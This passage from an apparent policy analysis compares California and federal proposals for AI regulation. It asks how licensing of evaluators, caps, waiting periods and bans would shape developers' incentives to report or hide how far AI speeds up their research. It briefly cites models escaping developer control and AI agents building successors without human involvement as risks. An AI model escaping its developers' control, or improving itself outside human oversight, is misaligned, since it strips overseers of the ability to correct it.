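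California's plan does better on assessment. According to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026), the state would license evaluators, could revoke their licences, and would consider assigning them to companies. At a state hearing in October, METR's Rif Saurous described "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers so that they would keep working with the evaluators. State assignment would remove much of that pressure. Wiblin adds that evaluators would have full access and that the state, unlike readers of METR's November assessment, would see their findings without redactions.

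Companies would also have to prove that they complied with the rules. If a company couldn't, a court could bar it from developing its models further until it did. Companies would then lose most of the benefit of vague reports and missing records. The recommendations would extend the state's whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees, and shorten the deadline for reporting critical safety incidents from 15 days to 48 hours.

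Jefferson Public Radio reports that the group suggested funding a public computing service through a surcharge on the fees that AI companies pay to auditors. This would work against the other designs, because it would make each audit more expensive and give companies another reason to want as little auditing as the law allows. A flat charge on every covered developer could raise the same money without that effect.

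The legislature was due to return on 7 December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to work with it on the recommendations starting in January. According to Wiblin, when Becerra welcomed the report he mentioned standards, verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority, but not the cap.

A law passed in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. The legislature could make it effective immediately with a two-thirds vote, or pass it by simple majority in a special session, in which case it would take effect about three months after the session ended. The start date matters because, according to Pistillo and colleagues, frontier developers expect AI agents to be building their own successors without human involvement in 2027 or 2028. A reporting rule that starts after that would miss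 the period in which a rising figure could serve as a warning.

### Federal bills and drafts

The FRONTIER Act, described in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), bases its duties on the developer's size, so a developer can't escape them by reporting a lower acceleration of AI research. IFP explains that developers would periodically send the Commerce Department a confidential summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. They would also have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and state whether internal use was involved.

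California's current law requires similar summaries, but a developer can leave acceleration out of them by not treating speed as a catastrophic risk. Hashim and colleagues report that the revised FRONTIER Act, which Representative Lori Trahan outlined on 19 November, adds a category of catastrophic risk for recursive self-improvement. This would make acceleration harder to leave out, though a developer could still describe the risk without giving a number unless the law required one.

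Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act mentions acceleration directly. Its test for an internal model, as quoted by IFP, is whether the model "when unprompted" has shown that it can "materially accelerate or automate" AI research. Read literally, this would exclude most of the acceleration that developers now report, since researchers tell their AI agents what to do. A developer could reach 2.4x with agents that only follow instructions and have nothing to report under this test. The test also turns a quantity into a yes-or-no question, so it recreates the single threshold without stating its level.

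According to PYMNTS, the Commerce Department would set the reporting thresholds later, in consultation with AI developers and other experts. Developers understand the measurements best, but they would also benefit from high thresholds. The department would have to tell congressional leaders about the most serious incidents within 48 hours, so even a report that triggers no duty could quickly bring political attention.

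Anthropic's draft federal bill would give developers less reason to fear reporting a high capability gain. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could seek a block, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington.

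A developer at 2.4x would have little to gain by reporting 1.9x, since speed alone wouldn't meet that test. But for the same reason, the draft would do little about acceleration that hadn't yet produced an imminent danger. The Commerce Department would also register the evaluators, receive their warnings and bring the court cases, so developers might be guarded with the department even about matters that couldn't lead to a case. The draft would override some state laws on disclosure and outside evaluation, possibly including stronger rules in California.

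Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since gone further than the draft. On 30 November, he published an outline for legislation that included a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a powerful new model to build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. He also proposed embedded evaluators with access similar to an employee's.

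How much progress a developer would lose during such a wait depends on the model. If a new model would raise the developer's acceleration from 1.6x to 1.9x, each day of waiting would lose 0.3 days of progress at the pace without AI, and the whole wait would lose 18 to 27 days. If the model would instead raise acceleration to 4x, the wait would lose 144 to 216 days. The developer would therefore have the most reason to understate the gains from the models the rule is meant to catch, for example by presenting one as a minor update. An evaluator with employee-like access could test that claim by using the model.

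A ban would create a much larger incentive to hide acceleration. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would halt the training of systems above 10^25 computing operations until a new federal department is fully staffed and has set safety rules, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. It would also restrict systems that could help create superintelligence, with up to 20 years in prison for some reckless violations. Under such a law, an accurate report of high acceleration could be used as evidence in a prosecution. The bill's supporters could reply that the pause depends on computing power, which the government can trace without candid reports.

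None of the federal packages will pass easily. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin counts at least 250 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so a bill that President Trump opposed would need about 40 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans even if every Democrat supported it. Wiblin sees signs that whistleblower protection and incident reporting could attract that many. If he is right, protections for people who reveal under-reporting may become law before any requirement that developers report acceleration.

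### The case against new mandates

The Trump administration opposes most of these measures on principle. The Standard reports that the administration's Executive Order 14409 rejects "overly burdensome regulation" and rules out mandatory licensing of new models before release. Critics of stricter rules also warn that slowing American developers could weaken the country against its competitors. That warning applies much more to caps and waiting periods than to reports, which slow research only if they take up researchers' time or lead to further rules.

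The direct cost of reporting also looks small for companies of this size. According to Baker Botts, the framework behind Anthropic's draft would cover developers of very large models only if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. At the $10 million assessor's fee used in the earlier example, a yearly assessment would cost a covered developer less than 2% of its AI revenue or less than 1% of its AI research budget. The assessment would also take time from the few people who understand the company's research best, and a developer in a close race may value that time more than the money.

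Leaks are a more serious objection. A full explanation of why a developer's research is speeding up would help any competitor that obtained it, and every government office that stores a copy is another target for spies. Wiblin thinks it's entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing advanced models from American companies. IFP considers the risk manageable because leading developers in both countries probably already understand most of the general technical measures. It would still keep some recent breakthroughs out of public reports. A regulator could reduce the risk by collecting only the figures and sending assessors to read the explanation at the company.

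A government could also misuse the reports, for example by citing a high acceleration figure to justify a shutdown meant to punish a company for its politics. Hashim and colleagues call the present federal executive "capricious" and mention its conflict with Anthropic earlier in 2026. California's plan would let the state order an immediate shutdown if a danger was imminent and the company wasn't already acting, while Anthropic's draft would require a judge's approval. Getting that approval might take too long in an emergency, but requiring it makes accurate reporting less risky because a developer has less reason to fear an arbitrary response. A state could allow an immediate shutdown and require a judge to review it within days.

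Developers might also move their research out of reach of the rules. Wiblin argues that they couldn't move all their researchers out of California within months, and that the state's laws can, within limits, cover companies that merely do business there. But computing work is easier to move than people. As AI agents take over more of the research, a developer could run it through a foreign subsidiary while its staff stayed in San Francisco. Reports should therefore cover the whole company, wherever its chips are. Such broad coverage would strengthen the claim that California is regulating beyond its borders, a legal challenge Wiblin expects along with others based on free speech and due process.

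IFP wants developers to publish far more about automated research than they do now, including how much human review each type of task gets, how far internal models are ahead of public ones, and how computing power is split between experiments designed by AI and those designed by people. But it recommends against requiring this by law. It would reserve legal duties for risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the documents that describe how models should behave. It also warns against rules that put more cautious companies at a disadvantage or create a regulator likely to be misused.

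Voluntary publication avoids most of the dangers of a mandate, and a developer that can stay silent has little reason to lie. But silence then becomes the easiest way to under-report. If four of five developers published the same measure, outsiders would suspect the fifth of withholding something. At present, though, each company chooses its own measures, so a developer whose acceleration had jumped could publish a different measure and nobody would notice the omission. A mandate limited to a few common measures would prevent this, while letting developers decide whether to publish more sensitive details.
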